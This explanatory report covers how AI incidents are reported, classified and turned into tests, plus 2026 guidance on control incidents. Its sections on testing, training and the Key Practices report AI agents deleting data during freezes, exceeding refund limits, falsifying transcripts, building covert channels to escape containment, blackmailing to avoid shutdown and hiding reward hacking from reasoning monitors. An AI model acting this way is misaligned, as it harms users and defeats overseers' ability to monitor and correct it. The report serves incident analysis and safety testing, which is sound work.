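SB 53's incident provisions require a developer to inform the state, and in an emergency another suitable authority, but not the people or organisations its model has harmed. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them. A duty to notify victims would let them secure their systems, preserve their own evidence and decide whether to seek compensation. They would need only the date, a description of what the model did and an assurance that the company would keep the logs, not the company's trade secrets.

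## What must a report contain for failures to be compared?

Companies could obey every reporting law and still produce reports that nobody can combine. Suppose two online shops use AI customer service agents that may refund up to $200 without staff approval. Over one weekend, both agents issue larger refunds. The first shop reports 140 unauthorised refunds, names the model behind its agent and files the case under "financial loss". The second reports one incident, says only that it used "an AI chatbot" and files the case under "failure to follow instructions".

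Both reports are honest, but one counts 140 refunds and the other counts one incident, so adding them gives a meaningless total. An analyst can't tell whether the two agents ran on the same model, or whether one fix would help both shops. A search for financial losses would find only the first shop's report, because the second shop classified its failure by cause, not harm.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe similar problems in real cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. When several cars of the same model crash, the public reports often lack the technical details needed to tell whether the causes differed.

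Software doesn't solve the problem of deciding what counts as one incident. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 264,776 news reports into incidents. In early experiments, a rule that merged two reports whenever a third matched both put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. A later rule, which required every report in a group to match every other, produced 54,386 incidents. In a test on reports that human editors had sorted into 351 incidents, the software found 476, or 36 percent too many.

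### The OECD's common form

In February 2025 the OECD published a common form for reporting AI incidents and hazards. Perset, Aranda and Rispal designed it in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), starting with 88 possible questions from four sources: the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's incident monitor, product-recall portal and scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept 10 questions that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

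Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the company and the name and version of the system are all optional. That makes sense for reports from customers, who may not know which model a chatbot uses, but less sense for reports from the company that runs the chatbot. The framework allows authorities to make more fields mandatory.

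Many questions come with a list of answers, which makes reports easier to compare. But the answers to the question about the AI system's link to the incident mix how much the system contributed ("direct cause" and "contributing factor") with what went wrong ("human error").

The form also lacks a proper measure of exposure. The closest field records how widely the system is deployed, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, which is too vague for calculating a failure rate. The form has a question on whether the incident was linked to training data, the model or the interaction of several AI systems, but no field for an agent's instructions or the permissions of its tools. Someone reporting the loss of PocketOS's data would have to describe the access token's excessive permissions in free text, where a search might miss them.

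### Two standards based on the form

In spring 2025 the OECD asked a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, to turn the OECD framework into a standard. Garris, who edits the resulting project, describes it in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. In March 2026 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published its own specification based on the form.

| Document | Scope | Fields | Stage | What it leaves out |
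|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Reports of incidents and hazards, from anyone | 29, of which 7 are mandatory | Published | Exposure; an agent's instructions and permissions; guidance on preventing or correcting failures |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Reports from any organisation that provides or uses AI | 36 in the working draft | In development, with a target of October 2027 | Who must report, when and to whom; how to run a reporting system |
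| ETSI TS 104 158 | A machine-readable version of the OECD form, and a way for databases to find one another | 30, of which 8 are mandatory | Parts 1 and 2 published | The same gaps as the OECD form; a separate Part 3 is meant for security incidents |

The original proposal for ISO/IEC 25870 covered incidents "that have occurred", according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870*. The working draft also covers events that could result in harm, explicitly including near misses. This is an improvement, but ISO would then call some events incidents that the OECD calls hazards. Anyone combining the two sets of reports would have to sort them by severity first. Garris says compatibility with the OECD framework is a guiding principle of the project.

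ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) defines a very short record that gives a database's address, contact and terms of access, so that databases can find and exchange reports without a central authority. While preparing the document, ETSI's committee found that people concerned with AI safety needed different information from people concerned with AI security, so it planned a separate security format.

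ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) contains the reporting form. It adds one mandatory field to the OECD's 29, for the version of the reporting format. The field for the AI system's version is still optional.

ETSI's version also contains some apparent copying errors, which are easy to fix. Its list of severity levels omits the OECD's "disaster" and includes "incident" twice, so for now a database that follows ETSI would label the worst events differently from one that follows the OECD. Its list of tasks omits "content generation", so a report about a deepfake generator would have to describe the task in free text. The printed template for checking records lacks several commas, and a program would reject it until someone added them.

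### Logs

Investigators can't fill in a report form with information that nobody kept. If a shop keeps its payment records but overwrites its AI agent's old instructions, they may never learn what the agent was supposed to do on the day it failed.

ISO/IEC 24970 is a planned standard for the logs that AI systems keep while they run. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), it reached its final draft in spring 2026, but as of June it was not yet finished. A related European standard, at an earlier stage, is meant to help companies comply with the logging rule in the EU's AI Act.

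iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* reproduces part of an earlier draft, on which voting began in November 2025. It describes three kinds of trigger for a log entry:

- something that happens in operation, such as a user's request or a software error;
- a warning from automated monitoring, for example that inputs no longer resemble those the system was designed for;
- an intervention by a person.

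An entry can record the time, the component involved, the type of event and the data. Where the risk warrants it and the technology allows, the logs must let people trace connections between events. An investigator could then follow a refund from the customer's message through the agent's decision to the payment. The company must also document how it chose which events to log and what the system does if its log runs out of memory.

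The draft's weak point is that each company chooses which events to log based on its own assessment of risk. A shop worried about dishonest customers might log every complaint and payment but not every change to its agent's instructions. The draft says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". It also requires organisations to work out how to protect the integrity of their logs, which is sensible now that some of OpenAI's agents have falsified their transcripts.

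### Harm, technical cause and type of risk

Analysts can classify the incidents in AIID under several schemes. The three main ones cover different aspects of an incident, so the same incident can have a label in each.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed its scheme to identify harm. It separates *tangible* harm, such as an injury or lost money, from *intangible* harm, which people usually can't observe directly. It also distinguishes actual harm from near misses. The first shop's loss would count as tangible financial harm, regardless of its cause.

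Analysts use the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme to record what a system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault led to the failure. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential". Pittaras and McGregor (2022) report in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that about 51 percent of the annotations on the first 41 incidents were marked "potential", which reflects how little press reports reveal about causes. GMF is less useful for a deepfake scam, because the software may have worked as its makers intended.

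MIT's scheme sorts incidents into seven domains of risk, such as discrimination or malicious use, and 24 subdomains. It also classifies causes, but only by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. If the shop's agent ignored its limit, the labels would be "AI", "unintentional" and "after release", which would also fit many unrelated failures. If a customer had tricked the agent, the first two labels would change and the incident would probably move to another domain. Even these broad labels can therefore depend on facts that a report leaves out.

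### Do different people choose the same labels?

When Paeth and colleagues wrote, AIID held more than 750 incidents. People had classified 214 of them with CSET's scheme and 188 with GMF. MIT uses a language model to classify the whole database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on 10 incidents.

The experts often disagreed. Their kappa, where 1 would mean complete agreement, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. MIT used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On the EU's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance.

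MIT then clarified its instructions, and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five sets of labels. Agreement may be lower on other incidents, because MIT developed and tested the new instructions on the same 10. MIT plans to test them on more incidents.

The comparison also favours the models. MIT measured how well the experts agreed with each other, but it measured how well the models agreed with the labels the experts settled on after discussion. Suppose two experts agree on six incidents out of 10, and after discussion they choose each expert's label for two of the other four. Each expert then matches the final labels on eight incidents. A model that matches the final labels on seven beats the human score of six, even though it did worse than either expert.

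Zhang and colleagues report a higher kappa, 0.74, for experts who labelled 2,285 incidents by cause, domain and EU risk level. But a language model had suggested labels first, so the experts may have agreed partly because they accepted the same suggestions. The model that later classified the full collection matched 80 percent of the experts' labels for whether a person or an AI system was responsible, but only 54 percent for risk level. It matched 94 percent for timing, perhaps because nearly all the incidents happened after release and it could match most labels by always giving that answer.

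People seem to agree more when they label concrete actions. For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), three people labelled what organisations and others had done to repair the harm in 200 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. They agreed 93 percent of the time, and a language model matched their labels 87 percent of the time. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, so they can't be compared directly with kappa. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a much smaller test in which three people labelled five incidents. They disagreed most about harm, a subject two of them knew much less about.

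Reports should include amounts wherever possible, as well as severity ratings. Two analysts may disagree about whether a loss of $49,000 is serious, but they can both use the number, even if the severity scale later changes.

### One report, three possible authors

The first shop's case shows who can supply this information. On Thursday, March 5, the developer of the agent's model released a new version under the same name. On Friday, the shop rewrote the agent's instructions. The $200 limit existed only in those instructions, and the payment system would accept any amount. Over the weekend, the agent received 700 requests for more than $200. It should have passed them all to staff, but it approved 140, worth $49,000.

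The table is a shortened version of the completed report. Asterisks mark mandatory fields in the OECD's form, and the last three rows are not in that form.

| Field | Entry | Journalist | Shop | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description* | Agent approved 140 refunds above its limit | Partly, from customers | Yes | Only if the shop shares its records |
| Person reporting* | Shop's head of customer service | Own details | Own details | Own details |
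| Supporting material* | Payment records and conversations | Screenshots | Yes | The model's inputs and outputs, if kept |
| AI system's link to the incident* | Direct cause | As an allegation | Yes | Partly |
| Severity and type of harm* | Incident; economic | Yes | Yes | If told |
| First known occurrence | March 6, 6:10 p.m. | Date of the first complaint | Yes | No |
| Amount of harm | $49,000 | Rough estimate | Yes | No |
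| System and version | Agent's name and exact model version | Agent's name | Agent's name and settings | Exact model version |
| Action taken | Payment system now rejects refunds above $200 | The shop's announcement | Yes | Changes to the model only |
| Instructions and permissions | Limit in the instructions but not in the payment system | No | Yes | Instructions, if kept |
| Exposure | 700 requests above the limit | No | Yes | No |
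| Technical cause | Not yet established | No | Some of the evidence | Some of the evidence |

The journalist could fill in all seven mandatory fields without knowing the model's version, the number of refunds or the cause. If all three parties sent in a report, a database might count three incidents, because neither the OECD's form nor ETSI's version has a field for a shared incident number.

The journalist also couldn't tell whether the shop had really changed its payment system. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents. They caution that a report of a response doesn't show that anyone carried it out or that it worked.

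Only the shop knows the exposure, which is the number of requests above the limit that its agent handled. The first shop's agent wrongly approved 140 of 700 such requests, or 20 percent. Suppose the second shop's single "incident" consisted of 30 wrongful refunds out of 50 such requests. The second agent would have failed 60 percent of the time, three times the first agent's rate, although its shop reported far fewer failures.

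The shop and the developer had each changed something just before the failure, so neither could easily find the cause alone. Together they could replay the 700 requests with all four combinations of old and new model and old and new instructions, several times each because a model's answers vary. The developer has the old model, and the shop has the requests and, if it kept them, the old instructions. If the agent exceeded its limit only with both the new model and the new instructions, each company could truthfully say that its own change was harmless by itself.

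The shop doesn't need to wait for the answer, since a limit in the payment system will stop the losses either way. The answer matters more to the developer's other customers, who may be relying on written limits that the new model is less likely to follow.

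## How do recorded failures change tests and work inside AI companies?

Once the shop and the developer had found the cause, either could replay the 700 refund requests after every change to check whether the agent had begun to exceed its limit again. Engineers call this a *regression test*, a test that they rerun to check that a known failure has not returned. Someone still has to build such a test, even when a good incident report makes it possible.

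### From a deleted database to a test

Suppose a company wants to be sure that its coding agent won't delete a live database during a declared freeze on changes, as Replit's did in July 2025. Its engineers first reconstruct the conditions of that failure. They need a copy of the database filled with invented records, the same tools and permissions, the messages in which the user declared the freeze, and whatever the agent saw just before the deletion, such as a query that unexpectedly returned nothing. They then run the original version of the agent in this copy many times. If it never deletes anything, they have probably left out a condition that mattered. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the Therac-25's failure until the hospital's physicist told them how fast the operator had typed.

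If the agent deletes the data in, say, 12 runs out of 100, the engineers can look for the cause by changing one detail at a time, such as letting the query return normal results or rewording the freeze. It is hard to guess which details matter. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so running only the "Claude" version would have underestimated the problem.

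Next, the engineers build variants that keep the suspected cause and change the rest, because an agent might otherwise pass the test by handling one familiar scene correctly.

| Variant of the freeze test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| The freeze appears in a project file instead of the user's latest message | Whether the agent looks for restrictions |
| Fifty other requests come between the freeze and the empty query | Whether the agent still observes the freeze late in a long session |
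| The disk is full, and deleting data would free some space | Whether a different problem also leads to deletion |
| The agent manages an inbox instead of a database | Whether the failure extends to other work |
| The user lifts the freeze and asks the agent to delete an old table | Whether the agent still does legitimate work |

The last variant matters because an agent that refused to do anything would pass all the others.

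The engineers also have to decide what counts as a pass. They should compare the database before and after each run, since an agent's own report may be wrong. According to Kumar and colleagues, AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, also inspects the state of the test environment after each task, and it includes 97 harmless tasks and 629 security cases.

A language model may behave differently each time, so a single clean run proves little. An agent that deletes the data in 2 percent of runs has a 67 percent chance of getting through 20 runs without a deletion (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars, 300 clean runs would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below about 1 percent. That might be enough for an agent that occasionally words an email badly, but not for one that can destroy a company's records. Showing that the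 rate was below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, and real freezes would still differ from the simulated ones. For a failure this serious, removing the agent's permission to delete anything during a freeze would be wiser. The engineers can then test the permission by ordering the deletion themselves and confirming that the database rejects it.

The company then reruns the test on every release, including those that change only the agent's instructions or tools. Anthropic seems to do something similar. The website Failure First's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists a test of destructive actions in production systems, on which the new model scored 0.8 percent and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.2 percent. A regression test should provide this kind of comparison, though how much it means depends partly on whether Anthropic had trained the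 new model on similar cases.

### What a benchmark of attacks leaves out

Companies can also use public benchmarks, whose designers may have had quite different failures in mind. InjecAgent, published in 2024, tests whether agents fall for *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The emailed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot was one example. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user might call on with each of 62 attacks.

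Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent's test cases with the public failures in their Agent Incident Registry, which divides agents into twelve kinds of deployment. They matched 434 cases to office assistants, 434 to web-browsing agents and 186 to coding agents, but none to the other nine kinds, such as consumer chatbots and systems of several agents. The matching required judgement because InjecAgent runs every case in the same generic test program. The proportions reflect little more than the InjecAgent designers' choice of tools, since 434 is seven tools times 62 attacks and 186 is three tools times 62.

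The more important gap is that all 1,054 cases involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures without one, and 87 of those caused realized harm. The figure of 92 somewhat overstates the gap, because 44 of those failures (my subtraction from the paper's counts) involved physical machines that generative AI was not controlling, which a test of language-model agents could hardly cover. Among the other 48, the fairest comparison is with the 38 in which a generative system itself took the action, 34 of which caused realized harm.

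InjecAgent is meant to test only one type of attack, so leaving out other failures is not a fault in its design. But a company would be wrong to treat a good score as evidence that its agent is safe in general. An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still delete a database during a freeze. The two failures also need different remedies, because a defence that makes an agent ignore instructions hidden in documents does not stop it from ignoring its own user.

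Kumar and colleagues audited only InjecAgent in detail, but two other well-known benchmarks would not cover failures without an attacker either. AgentDojo's security cases are also attacks, and AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. To cover these failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the agent's workload, the state of the system it works in, its permissions and its ways of recovering from mistakes. The freeze variants do some of this.

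### Choosing which failures to test

The number of records of each type is a poor guide to how a company should divide its testing effort. A company that followed the counts in the Agent Incident Registry would devote 41 percent of its tests to vulnerabilities that researchers and companies had disclosed (199 of 487 records) and only 19 percent to failures without an attacker, even though the first group contains two cases of realized harm and the second contains 87. Dividing the effort by realized harm would not be much better, because it would favour the failures that victims and journalists happen to notice.

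Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts to set priorities because the counts depend heavily on who publishes. A better guide is how much damage a failure could do with a particular product's permissions, and how often the product will encounter the conditions that cause the failure. One well-documented database deletion is enough reason to test an agent that can delete databases.

A company still has to find the incidents that resemble its own plans. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026), a post on the AI Incident Database's blog, explains why searching by vendor or model name works badly. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most instructive incident may involve someone else's model. The post recommends comparing what each system was for.

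Trustible, which sells software for governing AI, matches systems that companies are planning with past incidents involving systems that had a similar purpose. Incident reports mostly describe what went wrong, and in companies' own documents the purpose of a system is hard to find among details about data handling and approvals, so Trustible uses a language model to write a short statement of each system's purpose. The statement for the failed system is one that somebody might plausibly have written before its release, and the statement for the planned system uses only what the company is willing to disclose. The software then converts both statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar they are. A company planning to offer programmers live code suggestions could find an incident in which a different product had produced unlicensed code.

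Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may misstate a system's purpose and that finding no match doesn't mean there is no risk. They don't report how often the matches are relevant, or whether any company has changed a product because of one. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the database but did not pay for the article.

Matching incidents by purpose can also miss failures that share a mechanism. A company planning an inbox assistant would probably find OpenClaw's deleted emails but not Replit's deleted database, because tidying email and writing software are different purposes. Both agents disregarded an explicit instruction from their users, so the assistant's designers would benefit from reading about both. A second search, by permissions and type of error, would help them find both incidents.

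### Replaying real conversations through safety filters

Many companies put a filter between a chatbot and its users to block harmful messages. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked whether such filters would have caught past failures. The researchers, from the AI-testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources. They kept 68 conversations for which credible evidence and most of the text were public. In one, Meta's BlenderBot named a Dutch politician when a user asked who was a terrorist.

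The researchers also made a corrected version of each conversation, with the same user messages but proper answers from the chatbot. GPT-4o drafted the corrections and people edited them. Like the last variant of the freeze test, these pairs can expose a filter that blocks everything, because it will block the harmless conversations too.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten filters and, for comparison, three general-purpose language models they instructed to act as filters. Seven of the ten filters caught at most half of the harmful conversations. The table shows six of the ten filters, followed by the three language models.

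| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
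| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The last column gives false alarms as a percentage of the 68 harmless conversations. The paper's "false positive rates" instead divide false alarms by all the conversations a filter flagged. LLM Guard, for example, flagged 35 of the 68 corrected conversations, or 51 percent, but the paper gives its rate as 40 percent.

Even these figures may overstate how well some of the filters performed. For filters that could not process whole conversations, the researchers counted flagging either the user's or the chatbot's messages as a success in the harmful version, but checked only the chatbot's messages in the corrected version. A filter that flagged the user's question could therefore get credit for catching the failure without a penalty for blocking a good answer to the same question.

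The filters may still work well for what their makers designed them to do, despite their low scores. Misinformation and fabrication made up more than a third of the incidents, and a filter without access to the facts can't recognise a false statement about a politician. The three language models, which are now old, had an advantage because their instructions listed the ten types of hazard that the researchers had derived from these same incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues say that 68 conversations are too few for a quantitative benchmark, so the one-conversation difference between Claude and GPT-4o isn't meaningful. The collection is more useful for checking a company's own filter. If the filter misses the BlenderBot conversation, the company knows that it needs another protection against that type of failure.

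### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

Le Jeune and colleagues also recorded what companies did after the chatbots failed. In 69 percent of the incidents the company made no operational change, in 19 percent it patched the system, and in 12 percent it shut the system down. Some companies may have made repairs without announcing them, so 69 percent is probably too high. Companies rarely provide detailed accounts.

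One of the best accounts of a failure is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o. It explains that the model also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

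Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged this behaviour, but none of its release tests measured it. The company trusted the users' reaction over the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

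The trial with users was a weak check because it judged the model partly by ratings similar to those used in its training, a flaw that other companies could easily overlook. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training, and OpenAI suspected that these ratings favoured agreeable answers. A model that had learned to please people would naturally do well in the trial.

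OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to explain even small updates and their known limitations. Willison, who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared the fuller account to a good report on a service outage.

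OpenAI confirmed that it had carried out the immediate remedy, returning users to the earlier version. It promised the other changes a week after the launch, and no one outside the company seems to have published a check of whether it made them. Convincing evidence would include sycophancy scores for each later release, or an example of a launch that OpenAI delayed because testers disliked the model's behaviour. The changes that OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face attack in 2026 need the same kind of follow-up.

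### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. If training penalises the model for what it writes there, the model may learn to stop mentioning the cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning.

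Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent, so somebody who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The model failed to mention 11.2 percent of its cheating at the start and 36.4 percent by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how much it cheated, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

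Google made a comparison that helps establish the cause. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for its remedy, though it comes from Google itself and concerns a small experiment. It supports Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning, but doesn't show that the company's safeguards would prevent the same accident in a larger run.

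Anthropic's experience suggests that this accident is easy to repeat. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). A technical error exposed a small number of Claude Opus 4.6's chains of thought to the signal that guided its training. A separate error, which Anthropic was slow to notice, affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and about 8 percent of the chains of thought in Mythos Preview's training. Redwood argues that after finding the smaller error, Anthropic should have reworked its process to prevent another.

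OpenAI made the same sort of mistake with several recent models and published an analysis that found no clear damage to its ability to monitor them. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood mostly agreed. The review was an outside check on how much harm the mistake had done, not on whether OpenAI had made it hard to repeat.

A regression test for this failure could be quite simple. The fault lies in the training software, so engineers would not have to interpret the model's behaviour. They could insert a distinctive string into the model's reasoning before each run and stop the run if the string ever reached the program that assigns rewards.

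### Training to the test

A company with a test based on a past failure may be tempted to train its models on similar cases until they pass. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in fictional scenarios that researchers had written to elicit such behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues later tried several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

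Researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas much like those in the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 answers in which the AI resisted temptation. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on answers that also explained why the AI should resist reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these answers reduced it to about 1 percent.

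Training on dilemmas like those in the tests nearly solved the problem by the usual standards of a regression test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. The company would have lost much of its ability to detect the problem without fixing most of it. Something similar seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. However, it misbehaved far more often in situations unlike the training cases than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

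A less direct method did better. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, instead of placing the AI itself under temptation. About 3 million tokens of this material matched the result that had taken 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model also did best on the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

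Of the company changes described here, this one was checked most thoroughly, because Kutasov and colleagues measured the result on situations they had not trained for. However, the tests were all Anthropic's own, and the audit was an older version. Good results on the audit also don't rule out failures that nobody has thought to test. In later simulations with 14 models from six companies, Anthropic described four more ways models misbehaved, including protecting another model against the user's instructions and trying to influence an evaluation.

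Training on a known failure is sometimes sensible. Kutasov and colleagues recommend it for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. It is risky when the failure is a symptom of a broader problem, and a company may not know which kind it has. The engineers with the freeze test could find out by training on some of the variants and saving the inbox and full-disk versions for testing. If the agent improved only on the variants it had trained on, they would know that it had only learned to pass the test.

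## Have AI failures shaped written safety standards?

When a company turns a past failure into a test, it protects only its own products. Other companies benefit if somebody writes the lesson into a standard, as engineers eventually did for boilers. Standards bodies and government agencies have produced or begun many AI standards since 2023, but most of these documents are based very little on recorded failures.

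### Managing, testing and measuring

A management standard might require a lamp factory to put somebody in charge of safety, keep a file of complaints and act on them, but a factory with an excellent complaints file can still sell dangerous lamps. A test standard might require that a machine can bend each type of cord several thousand times without exposing the wire. A performance standard would limit the outcome, for example to one fire a year per million lamps.

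ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks, audits itself and corrects what it finds, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. ISO took the structure from the general model it also uses for its quality and information security management standards, and did not build the requirements on a collection of AI failures. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for learning from failures, but it gives little information about how often the company's products fail. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which would put the first review in 2028.

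The European Union's planned *harmonised standards* set requirements for both organisations and products. They will cover subjects including risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Companies don't have to use them, but once the European Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. The drafters started from the Act's articles, so the standards reflect failures only where legislators already had them in mind. In October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public comment. Delays to the standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

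OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, published a list of the ten main risks of AI agents in December 2025. It includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused permissions and "rogue agents". The list sets no requirements that a company could pass or fail, but engineers can use it to choose their tests. Of the three, it has the best-documented connection to past failures, because OWASP's supporting material cites real cases, including the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and Replit's deleted database. Security specialists compiled the list, and most of its entries assume an attacker, so, like the public benchmarks, it gives less coverage to failures that involve no attacker.

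None of these documents sets a measured level of safety like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles, leaves developers to set their own targets. A limit for coding agents might be one destructive action per 10,000 tasks, but somebody would have to decide which actions count as destructive.

### The Key Practices of October 2026

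NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the federal guidance on control incidents, came out on October 16, 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The practices are voluntary, although the White House's task force took a harsher tone that day. Stan quotes its warning to developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

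The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operator's controls. Those controls may be implicit, so a case like the false homicide tip could count even though Anthropic had not expressly forbidden submitting forms. The company could still argue that the tip was not "significant" because the police system treated it as spam.

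A *control near-miss* requires only a foreseeable risk of such an incident, so the term is broader than "near miss" usually is. For example, it would probably apply if staff discovered that a supposedly isolated test machine was online before any agent had used the connection.

Four days later, a press release from the NSA (2026) made the definition less clear. It describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance also covers actions that affect nobody outside the company. Someone who read only the press release might conclude that the message board OpenAI's staff found on June 27 did not count as a control incident.

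The ten practices follow the stages of an incident. The last column gives a failure from 2026 that each stage brings to mind.

| Stage | Practices | A similar failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond | OpenAI's isolated agents shared a service and used it to exchange messages |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitoring itself | Anthropic took at least six months to find an intrusion; agents at OpenAI falsified transcripts |
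| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity | OpenAI let the June test run continue |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Agents built a new message board within about a day of OpenAI's restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |

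The recommendations on technical controls are fairly specific. Developers should give agents only the access their tasks require, confine communication between agents to intended channels, and route network access through a monitored gateway. Where possible, they should also discard infrastructure after a single use and limit network access to a strict list of approved destinations. They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

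OpenAI already had part of this in place. According to Kennedy's *Agentic containment escapes* (2026), the company's agents were allowed to use the package service, which could reach the internet. A list of approved destinations would not have helped, because the service would have been on it. Monitoring the service and expecting agents to attack it would have been more useful.

The recommendation most relevant to the June 27 decision is that companies write down in advance how they will respond to particular events, and automate the response. With a rule that any unapproved channel between agents stops the run, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to judge how serious the message board was. But the agencies leave the rules to each company. They ask companies to score the severity of control incidents and near misses, yet list severity scores among the areas for future work. So two companies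 could both follow the practices and respond to the same message board in opposite ways.

The Key Practices are mostly a management standard with some engineering advice. The advice includes testing the controls before relying on them, with both people and AI systems acting as attackers, but the Key Practices do not set a required number of attempts or a pass mark.

### Did the failures of 2026 shape the practices?

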